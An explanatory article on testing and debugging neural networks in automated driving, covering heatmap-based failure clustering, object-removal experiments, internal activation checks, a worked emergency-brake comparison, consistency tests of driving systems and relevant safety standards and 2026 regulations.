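A tester with thousands of failing images needs to know how many different problems they represent. Looking at each heatmap takes too long, and rare problems are easy to overlook. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a tool that groups the failures automatically. The researchers worked with IEE, which makes sensors for car interiors. Their main example is a network that classifies the direction of a driver's gaze from an image of the eye.

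HUDD uses relevance propagation to calculate how much each unit contributed to the wrong answer. The result is a heatmap for every layer, not only for the image. It then measures the distance between every pair of failing images:

distance = √(Σ (relevance of a unit for image A − relevance of the same unit for image B)²)

Suppose a layer has two units, and three images on which the network fails give relevances of (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7). The relevances for the first two images are 0.14 apart, while those for the first and third are 1.0 apart. The network probably failed on the first two for a similar reason, even if the images look different.

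The tool starts with every image in its own group and keeps merging groups that are close together. It repeats this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest groups. An engineer then looks at a few images from each group and works out what they share. In the gaze example, one group might contain faces turned so far to the side that one eye is barely visible. The simulator that produced the images rarely turned the head that far, so the network's average accuracy could look good despite its errors on these faces.

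Engineers can also use the groups to repair the network. They collect new unlabelled images, and HUDD picks those whose heatmaps are closest to the groups of failures. The engineers label only these and retrain the network with them. Fahmy and colleagues tried this on six networks from the car industry, each with roughly 500 to 5,400 failing images. HUDD sorted the failures into 11 to 20 groups per network, and retraining raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. This is the most complete use of attribution in a car so far, since it runs from finding a weakness to measuring the repair. However, the study measured accuracy on single images and did not show that driving became safer.

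The same group later found that the heatmaps were not the best basis for grouping failures. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) compared 99 ways of grouping failures on six networks, one of which predicts steering angles. They created failures with known causes, such as poor lighting or a badly adjusted camera, so they could check whether the failures in each group shared a single cause.

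The best method described each image with features from a separate network trained to recognize everyday objects, and did not use the network under test. For the best methods, an average of 94.3% of the images in a group had the same cause of failure, and the groups covered 96.7% of the causes. The methods also worked when a cause accounted for less than 10% of the failures.

This result may partly reflect which causes of failure were studied. Poor lighting is visible in the image, so a method that compares images has a good chance of finding it. If a network stops at red lights only when a car is braking ahead, the images it fails on might look like ordinary junctions, and grouping them by heatmap could work better. Attaoui and colleagues did not set out to test that case. But when the causes are visible, a tester can sort failures well without access to the network.

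### Removing an object instead of estimating its effect

To find out whether a network relies on the right objects, a tester can remove an object from the image and see whether the planned path changes. If the path stays the same, the network did not need that object in that scene. This test measures the effect of a real change to the input, while a heatmap estimates each pixel's importance from calculations on the original image and may be wrong.

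Removing an object can still mislead when either of two objects would be enough to make the car brake, as in the SHAP example. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by starting with an empty road and adding one vehicle at a time.

These two tests correspond to the two extremes of the SHAP calculation, which also includes every combination of objects in between. Adding objects one at a time takes much less computation, but it misses objects that matter only in combination, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian.

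Panda and colleagues erased objects from 210 street scenes in the nuScenes dataset to make 3,062 pairs of images. They ran Alpamayo 1 on both images in each pair, averaged the paths it generated for each image, and measured the distance between the two averages. Removing a bus moved the path by an average of 0.66 meters, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. The high ranking of traffic lights is reassuring because they take up little of the image.

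Removing larger objects generally had more effect. That makes sense for a truck in the lane ahead, but removing a larger object also means repainting more of the picture. Repainting an equally large patch of empty road would be a useful control. Without it, a tester can't tell how much of the 0.66 meters is due to the missing bus and how much to the repainted background.

Some of the rankings look like faults. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road was ranked above one stepping into the car's path, and a traffic light facing away from the camera was ranked above the car directly ahead. But the rankings depended heavily on the random seed, so a strange ranking is only a reason to repeat the test. Panda and colleagues did not trace any of these cases to a cause in the training data or correct it.

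They also report that 49.3% of the removals brought the model's best path closer to the one the human driver took, which they interpret as a sign that the model does not track the objects most important for safety. But we would expect about half to do so by chance if removals were as likely to help as to hurt. The size of the shift was also almost unrelated to whether the path improved (a correlation of 0.03), so a large shift shows that the model responded to the removal but does not show that the response was wrong.

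The test also made the model's task harder by giving it only a single still image from the front camera, so it could not tell whether a pedestrian was walking or standing. To judge the model as it would drive, a tester would need to remove the object from every frame and every camera.

Manalu and colleagues did this for Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo-R1 and AutoVLA. They chose the object named in the model's written reasoning as the reason for its plan, which produced 157, 164 and 104 test cases respectively. Erasing a car can leave the red glow of its taillights on the road, so they compared three editing tools and picked one that also removes shadows and reflections. Five people rated the quality of its images 4.61 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.65 for the next best tool. The researchers also discarded any case in which traces of the object remained.

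After the edit, none of the models' written reasoning still gave the missing object as a reason, but the planned path did not always match the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning was first to move right because of a stopped truck. With the edited images, it changed to moving left because of another vehicle, but the planned path stayed almost the same. A heatmap of either image could easily have missed this fault. The paper gives examples of such cases but does not count them, so it is unclear how common they are.

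### Looking for the fault inside the model

Panda and colleagues also followed each removal through the layers of Alpamayo 1. The model has a language part that interprets the scene and a separate part that generates the path. The researchers measured how much each removal changed the activations at the last position of the language part, where they expected the information to pass to the path generator. They then compared this with how much the removal changed the accuracy of the path, splitting both measures at the median:

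| | Small change in accuracy | Large change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small change in activations | 33.1% | 16.9% |
| Large change in activations | 16.9% | 33.0% |

If the two measures were unrelated, each group would contain 25% of the removals. Changes in the activations at this checkpoint therefore only modestly predict changes in the path's accuracy. In about one case in six, the accuracy changed a lot but the activations barely changed, so the information must have reached the path generator another way. A monitor at the checkpoint would miss those cases. The opposite cases, where the activations changed but the accuracy hardly did, would mislead a tester.

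### SHAP has found little so far

Few studies apply SHAP itself to driving planners, and there seems to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 in which engineers used it to find a planner's fault, then repaired and retested it. PixelSHAP works with traffic scenes, but it explains only a model's text answers, which can disagree with the path the model plans.

The work by Jost and colleagues comes closest to a full demonstration, because it revealed a real weakness in networks that predict other vehicles' paths. But their method needs the vehicle's true future path, so it can diagnose recorded scenes but can't correct predictions on the road. A full demonstration would have to go further, for example by using the diagnosis to change the training data and showing that the retrained network makes fewer mistakes on new scenes.

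SHAP could also show which part of an image triggered an alarm from an anomaly detector such as SelfOracle. This would help a tester distinguish a snow-covered road from a dirty lens, but it would not explain why the driving network fails, because SelfOracle does not analyze that network.

### Do heatmaps depend on what the network has learned?

A convincing heatmap that highlights the road and other cars may not reflect what the network learned, because an ordinary edge detector would highlight many of the same outlines. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on training. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output, and recomputed the heatmaps after each replacement. Randomizing the weights erases what a network learned, so its heatmaps should change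 if they depend on training.

In an experiment on image classifiers, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the trained weights were replaced with random ones, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. A tester can't use a map to find what went wrong in training if it looks alike for a trained and a random network. Testers can repeat the experiment on a driving network without new data or labels. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

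Deletion tests, like those of Shi and colleagues, are stricter. Guided Grad-CAM did worst in their test on camera images, which is consistent with its failure in the randomization test.

Researchers disagree about which attribution method is best. Fahmy and colleagues chose relevance propagation because they considered its maps precise and complete, but Stocco and colleagues rejected it because earlier research had reported that its maps can be noisy and look very similar for different classes. In XMutant's driving tests, Grad-CAM++ clearly beat random search, while integrated gradients did not find failures significantly faster than random search. For movie reviews, however, integrated gradients was one of the two best methods. A tester therefore has to check the chosen method on the network being tested.

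How much a flawed map matters depends on what the tester does with it. In XMutant, a bad map wastes simulation time but can't create a false failure, because the tool reports a failure only if the car leaves the road. In HUDD, a bad map may put images with different problems in one group. The engineer can notice this when looking at the images, and retraining shows whether the diagnosis helped. A failure monitor can also be useful without faithful maps, as long as its warnings are reliable on new drives and it does better than a monitor that needs less computation.

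When a tester uses a heatmap to check whether a network relies on the right cue, the map itself is the evidence. Suppose a car stops at a red light and the heatmap highlights the light but not the car in front. If the map is wrong and the network was responding to the car in front, the tester may approve a network that would follow another driver through a red light. The tester should therefore confirm the map by testing the network with a red light and no car in front, then with a stopped car in front and no red light.

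## How far does this fall short of gray-box testing of conventional software?

Gray-box testing of a driving network falls well short of that of conventional software, because nobody specifies what the network's hidden values should be, and retraining can change what those values mean. In other respects a network is easier to inspect than ordinary code, because a tester can record every value, compute exact gradients and change any activation. Conventional driving software also has weaknesses, so the gap is smaller than a comparison with an ideal program would suggest.

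### The same emergency brake, written and trained

A hypothetical emergency brake comes in two versions. The hand-written version calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to the vehicle ahead by the speed at which the gap is closing. It switches from "monitoring" to "braking" if it detects a vehicle, the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds and the driver is not steering away. It then brakes at 8 m/s². If the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), it starts braking 21 meters from it and needs 12 meters to stop.

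The trained version is a network that takes camera images and the car's speed and outputs a braking request. Engineers trained it on many recorded approaches, each labeled with the right amount of braking.

Suppose both versions fail the same simulated test. They start braking at the right moment, release the brakes 16 meters from the vehicle and brake again a second later. By then the car has covered another 11 meters. It has 5 meters left but needs 7 to stop, so it hits the vehicle.

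For the hand-written brake, the log shows the state changing back to "monitoring" at 16 meters. The specification requires the brake to hold until the car has stopped or the vehicle ahead has been gone for half a second, so the tester knows this state is wrong. The log also shows that the sensor missed the vehicle in one frame. The program treated this as an empty road, then waited a second to confirm the vehicle when it reappeared. An engineer changes the rule so that one empty frame no longer ends the braking, and the tester reruns the test.

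The network's log contains thousands of activations. One unit dropped from 0.9 to 0.2 at 16 meters, but no document gives its correct value. When the tester sets the unit back to 0.9, the network keeps braking, so the drop contributed to the failure. The tester still doesn't know what the unit represents or why it dropped. The cause may be a shadow, or a reflection in the other vehicle's rear window. The engineers can collect similar images and retrain the network, but the unit may then respond to something else.

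| Task | Hand-written brake | Trained brake |
|---|---|---|
| Read a named state | "Braking", with a time to collision of 1.4 s | Names exist only for inputs and designed outputs |
| Compare it with a specified value | Below 1.5 s, the state must be "braking" | Possible for the braking request and designed outputs, but not for hidden units |
| Measure coverage | Four tests show that each of the three conditions matters | One image runs all the code, and neuron coverage is a poor guide to faults |
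| Trace a failure to a cause | The log leads to a missed frame and a faulty rule | Interventions lead to units or layers, but there is no written rule to find |
| Repair it | Change the rule | Retrain or adjust weights, which may alter the response to other scenes |
| Reuse the test after an update | The names and limits stay the same unless the specification changes | Driving tests carry over, but tests on hidden units need checking again |

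The four tests in the coverage row satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict form of code coverage. It requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. In one test all three conditions hold, and in each of the others a different one is false. These tests would still miss the fault in the example, which appears only if a vehicle vanishes for a frame after braking begins.

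Tracing a failure is usually harder in real driving software than in this example. One common method ranks lines of code by how much more often they run in failing tests than in passing ones. But each module runs hundreds or thousands of times during a single simulated drive, and it is hard to tell which runs were correct. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found only 15 papers on locating, explaining or repairing faults in such systems. Some of the tools they describe rerun an accident with altered messages between modules to find the message that caused it. They left out end-to-end models, which they regard as black boxes.

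Repairs can go wrong in both kinds of software. Shaw and colleagues warn that automatic repair of ordinary code may fit the available tests too closely and cause new faults elsewhere. Retraining a network carries the same risk. They cite two works that repaired image classifiers for driving by finding the weights behind an error and changing only those. This disturbs a network less than retraining does, but the changed weights may still affect other decisions. Switching off features, as in the GTRS experiment, can improve driving without showing what was wrong.

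### Why hidden values have no specification

The programmers of the hand-written brake specified how to calculate the time to collision and what should happen at 1.5 seconds, but the engineers of the network specified only its output. If the last layer multiplies two activations by 4 and adds the results, activations of 0.9 and 1.1 produce 8 m/s² of braking, and so do activations of 2 and 0. Training penalizes error in the output, so both pairs receive the same penalty, and neither activation has a correct value by itself.

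A tester could record the usual range of each activation in successful tests and flag any value outside it. Surprise adequacy works similarly. But a usual value can still be wrong. If the network has learned to rely on the brake lights of the car ahead, its activations will stay within the usual range until a car with broken brake lights appears.

Even a network's inputs are hard to specify. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule that a network must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 meters ahead in the same lane. A program can easily check whether the network accelerated. But the input is a camera image, and nobody can write a formula over its pixels that covers every way a vehicle can be "in the same lane", including on curves, with worn markings or in poor light.

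Their solution is to describe the scene in words. They label training images with terms such as "in the same lane", adapt an image generator to the images that match a requirement, and run the network on new images from that generator. They tried this with 23 requirements on four datasets, one of them from driving. The method tests the network as a black box, so its requirements cover the network's behavior but not its intermediate layers.

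The 10-meter rule is also weaker than what a programmer would write for an emergency brake. It forbids acceleration but does not require braking. Mozumder and colleagues derived it from a Virginia law against following too closely, and made it lenient so that every violation would also break the law. But it is too strict at low speed. At 10 km/h, a two-second gap is less than 6 meters, so a car 8 meters behind another can speed up a little and keep a legal distance. The rule therefore needs a condition on speed.

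### What retraining does to a test

Hidden values can change even if the driving stays the same. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.9 and the next layer multiplies it by 4, so the unit contributes 3.6 m/s² to the braking. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and its constant raises the activation to 1.8, and halving the outgoing weight to 2 keeps the contribution at 3.6. The network brakes as before in every scene, but an assertion that this unit's activation stays below 1 now fails. Two units in a layer can also swap places, along with all their weights, without affecting the driving.

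Training from a new random start can produce any of these arrangements, or a network that relies on different cues. The five versions of QEANet, for instance, showed little agreement on which road users were helpful. If engineers continue training from the old weights, many units may keep their roles, but nothing in the training requires this.

A tester can still reuse the procedure for a linear probe by keeping a fixed set of labeled scenes, training a new probe on each version of the network, and repeating the interventions and their controls. A worse result from the new probe is only weak evidence that the network has lost the information. A failed check on the time to collision in the hand-written brake is much less ambiguous.

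Comparing the behavior of two versions avoids the problem. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a carmaker to review research on testing end-to-end models. One tool they reviewed, CoCoMagic, uses rules that describe how the driving should change when the scene changes. It searches for scenes in which two versions of a driving system differ in how badly they break a rule. It refines the scenes and the changes to them in parallel, and keeps the combinations that produce the largest differences.

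The practitioners thought this could support regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken anything that used to work. This was initial feedback, not the result of a trial. They had also listed reusing safety evidence across model updates as an open problem, and colleagues rated it 3.80 out of 5 for importance and urgency. There is little evidence so far on how well any internal test of a driving network works after the network is retrained.

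### Where a network is easier to inspect

Recording the internal state of conventional driving software can disturb it, because its modules have to meet deadlines and extra recording code slows them down. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for Apollo's planner by recording only the messages that pass between modules, such as the state of the traffic lights and the predicted paths of other vehicles.

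Simulated drives are not fully repeatable. Apollo's planner gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, but the modules run at their own rates, so the planner may receive slightly different messages in each run. In one scene, the car avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs. Across 6,158 generated scenes, 187 had collisions in some runs but not others. Huai and colleagues therefore worked out which messages the planner had used at each moment and ran the planner on them again. These tests repeatably detected all 658 collision failures that the full simulations had revealed, and reduced the time needed to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%.

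Someone testing the trained brake can save the camera images and the speed, then run the network on them later and record every activation without having to meet real-time deadlines. The results will be the same each time, apart from small rounding differences between computers. If the network keeps a memory of earlier frames, the tester has to save that too.

Neural networks also have the advantage of more useful gradients. The hand-written brake's output is zero at 21 meters and 8 m/s² just below that distance. On either side of this threshold, a small change in distance doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show that the threshold is near. A network's output usually changes more smoothly, and its gradient shows which small changes to the image would weaken the braking. The gradient is exact only for very small changes, so the tester still has to run the network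 to check larger ones.

Interventions are also simpler in a network than in an ordinary program. Changing one variable in a program by hand may leave others inconsistent, for example if the state is "braking" but the braking timer never started. Networks have a version of this problem, because an altered set of activations may never occur in real driving.

Designers can also restore some of what networks lack by adding named outputs. If the braking network has to calculate a time to collision and brake based on that number alone, the tester again has a named value, a unit and a correct answer, all of which still apply after retraining. But the network then can't respond to anything else in the images, such as a child about to step out from behind the vehicle. Letting it use other information from the images as well would solve this, but its braking might then not depend on the number.

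### Passing a hard test does not guarantee passing an easy one

Nobody can test every situation, so testers generalize from the tests a system has passed. They often assume a car that handles a hard case will also handle easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls a system with this property rational. It also defines determinacy, which means that if a system completes a maneuver from its starting point, it would also complete it from any later point along the way.

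They tested eight open driving systems, four modular and four end-to-end. In each scene, the car has to merge, change lanes or cross a junction while another vehicle approaches at the speed limit and a third stands farther along the car's route. The scene gets easier as the approaching vehicle starts farther away or the stationary one leaves more room. Five of the eight systems passed a hard version of a scene and then failed an easier one on safety:

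| System | Design | Scene | Share of tests with such a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | Lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Merging | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Lane change | 3.8% |
| MILE | End-to-end | Junction with traffic lights | 7.3% |
| TransFuser | End-to-end | Merging | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | Merging | 4.9% |

The table includes all four end-to-end systems but only one of the modular ones. The other modular systems can still be unsafe. LGSVL, for example, failed 31.5% of its merging tests, but its failures were in the hardest cases, where a tester would look first. The failures in the table are harder to find because they can occur anywhere.

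LMDrive also reacted to a vehicle that should not have affected its decision to merge. It merged ahead of a vehicle approaching from 35 meters away. When Li and colleagues added another vehicle behind that one, at 45 meters, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

None of the eight systems was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was when braking. Apollo needed 26.0 meters more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it started at that speed than when it had slowed to it from 30 m/s. For Autoware, another modular system, the difference was 22.1 meters. In one test, the Carla autopilot accelerated through a junction without hitting an approaching vehicle, reaching 6.3 m/s after 2.7 meters. When the researchers started a new test from that position and speed, with the other vehicle where it had been at that moment, the autopilot accelerated more gently and crashed.

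The hand-written emergency brake does not have this fault. Because it always brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs 6.25 meters to stop from 10 m/s, whether braking began at that speed or at a higher one. Li and colleagues show that a system is determinate if it chooses each step based only on the current state of the car and its surroundings. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee by design the rationality of an end-to-end model.

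A safe stop from 30 m/s therefore doesn't show that the car will stop safely from 27.5 m/s. Testers need to test easier cases as well as the hardest ones, and to start some tests in the middle of a maneuver. Likewise, an internal assertion that "stop" becomes the most likely maneuver in time may hold during a fast approach but fail during a slower one.

Recording internal values could help explain these results. A driving system may carry over values from earlier steps, such as the previous plan, and a test that restarts the car at the same speed and position does not restore them. If the behavior becomes consistent once the tester restores these values too, the cause is the system's memory. Li and colleagues did not try this. They tested open systems in simulation, so their failure rates may not apply to commercial cars, but their results are a strong reason not to assume either property.

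### What standards and the 2026 rules ask for

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, deals with faults in hardware and software. Its 2018 edition recommends measuring statement and branch coverage in unit tests and, for functions with the highest safety rating, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The related ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

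ISO/PAS 8800 fills this gap. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers first decide which parts of a system ISO 26262 still covers and which need the newer standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers trained models, including their weights. In the trained emergency brake, code coverage would therefore remain useful only for the ordinary code that passes on the braking request.

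The newer standard does not replace code coverage with an equivalent measure of hidden units. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a shift in focus from the implementation to the data and tools. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists sources from which developers should derive AI safety requirements, including the system's functions, the range of inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses that appear in use. None of these sources gives an expected value for an activation.

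ISO/PAS 8800 treats a lack of explainability as a risk, alongside poor robustness and poor generalization. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* mentions redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data as remedies, none of which requires an explanation of the network. The standard also assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that they have not done so for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over.

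General guidance on testing AI covers the inside of a network in more detail. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) describes neuron coverage and several related measures, but it is a technical report and so sets no requirements. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard on using formal methods to assess how robust a neural network is. These methods use the weights to prove that a small change to the input can't change the output too much, and they don't require names for the hidden units.

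On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must have audited safety processes, carry out credible tests and provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, *ADS* (2026), describes tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, followed by monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

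Siddartha Khastgir points out in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that the rules are technology neutral. They set requirements for how the vehicle performs, whether its software is hand-written or trained. A manufacturer could support its safety case with results from probes or interventions, but these summaries don't suggest that it must. A guidance document on evidence may give more detail, but it was still a draft in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is also preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements.

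### What testers do in practice

In the survey *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, 10 of the 20 participants who worked on end-to-end models said they use gray-box testing, 13 said they use black-box testing, and none reported white-box testing. These 20 were only a fifth of the survey's 100 participants, and three quarters of them worked at research institutes.

It is also unclear what the ten gray-box testers do. The survey suggests they may use SHAP or record activations at checkpoints inside the network, but these are its own examples of what the answers could mean. It concludes that such testing is still more limited in scope and depth than gray-box testing of traditional software. It attributes the lack of white-box testing to the network's inner workings not being directly accessible. A carmaker that buys a network may lack that access, but a team that trains its own has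 it.

Researchers in the survey often considered end-to-end models simpler than modular systems because they have fewer interfaces. People who put the systems into cars more often expected end-to-end models to create extra work, because an opaque network is harder to debug and to check against regulations.

In the study by Song and colleagues, four practitioners at a carmaker proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five rated them. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.40 out of 5 each, were how an end-to-end design changes the approach to testing and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. The question of how to adapt conventional methods such as unit testing scored 4.00. The ratings come from very few people at one company, but they concern the same gaps as the emergency-brake example.

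Research offers this company little help with internal tests. Song and colleagues searched 1,389 papers and found 17 that addressed the two top questions. Sixteen present methods for generating dangerous scenes, and one deals with completeness. One of the 16 methods, UniAda, uses the network's gradients to find pixel changes that disturb both steering and acceleration, but the practitioners doubted that a real camera would record such changes. The search terms were about testing and completeness, so the review may have missed work on probes or sparse autoencoders that is not described as testing.

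The practitioners also said that many of their test scenes are recordings they can't freely search or alter, and that their tools do not yet support large-scale simulation. Intervening on an activation may take only a moment, but confirming its effect in a closed-loop test requires a scene that the tester can change.

Testers may also lack access to the software. *Proposing an Information Management Framework for Efficient Testing Strategies of Automotive Integration* identifies 37 kinds of information that help with testing, from requirements to source code, and reports five experts' ratings of how hard each is to obtain and use. Large suppliers sometimes refuse to share information with smaller carmakers. Some carmakers get around this by forming joint ventures, having the supplier's engineers work in their offices or buying a license to the source code.

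The paper is about car software in general, but a source-code license would be less useful for a neural network. The code for the trained emergency brake lists the network's layers and calculations, but not what it learned. To repeat the supplier's internal tests, the carmaker would also need the weights, a way to run the network and record its activations, and labeled scenes for training probes. After every update, it would need the new weights and would have to recheck its probes.
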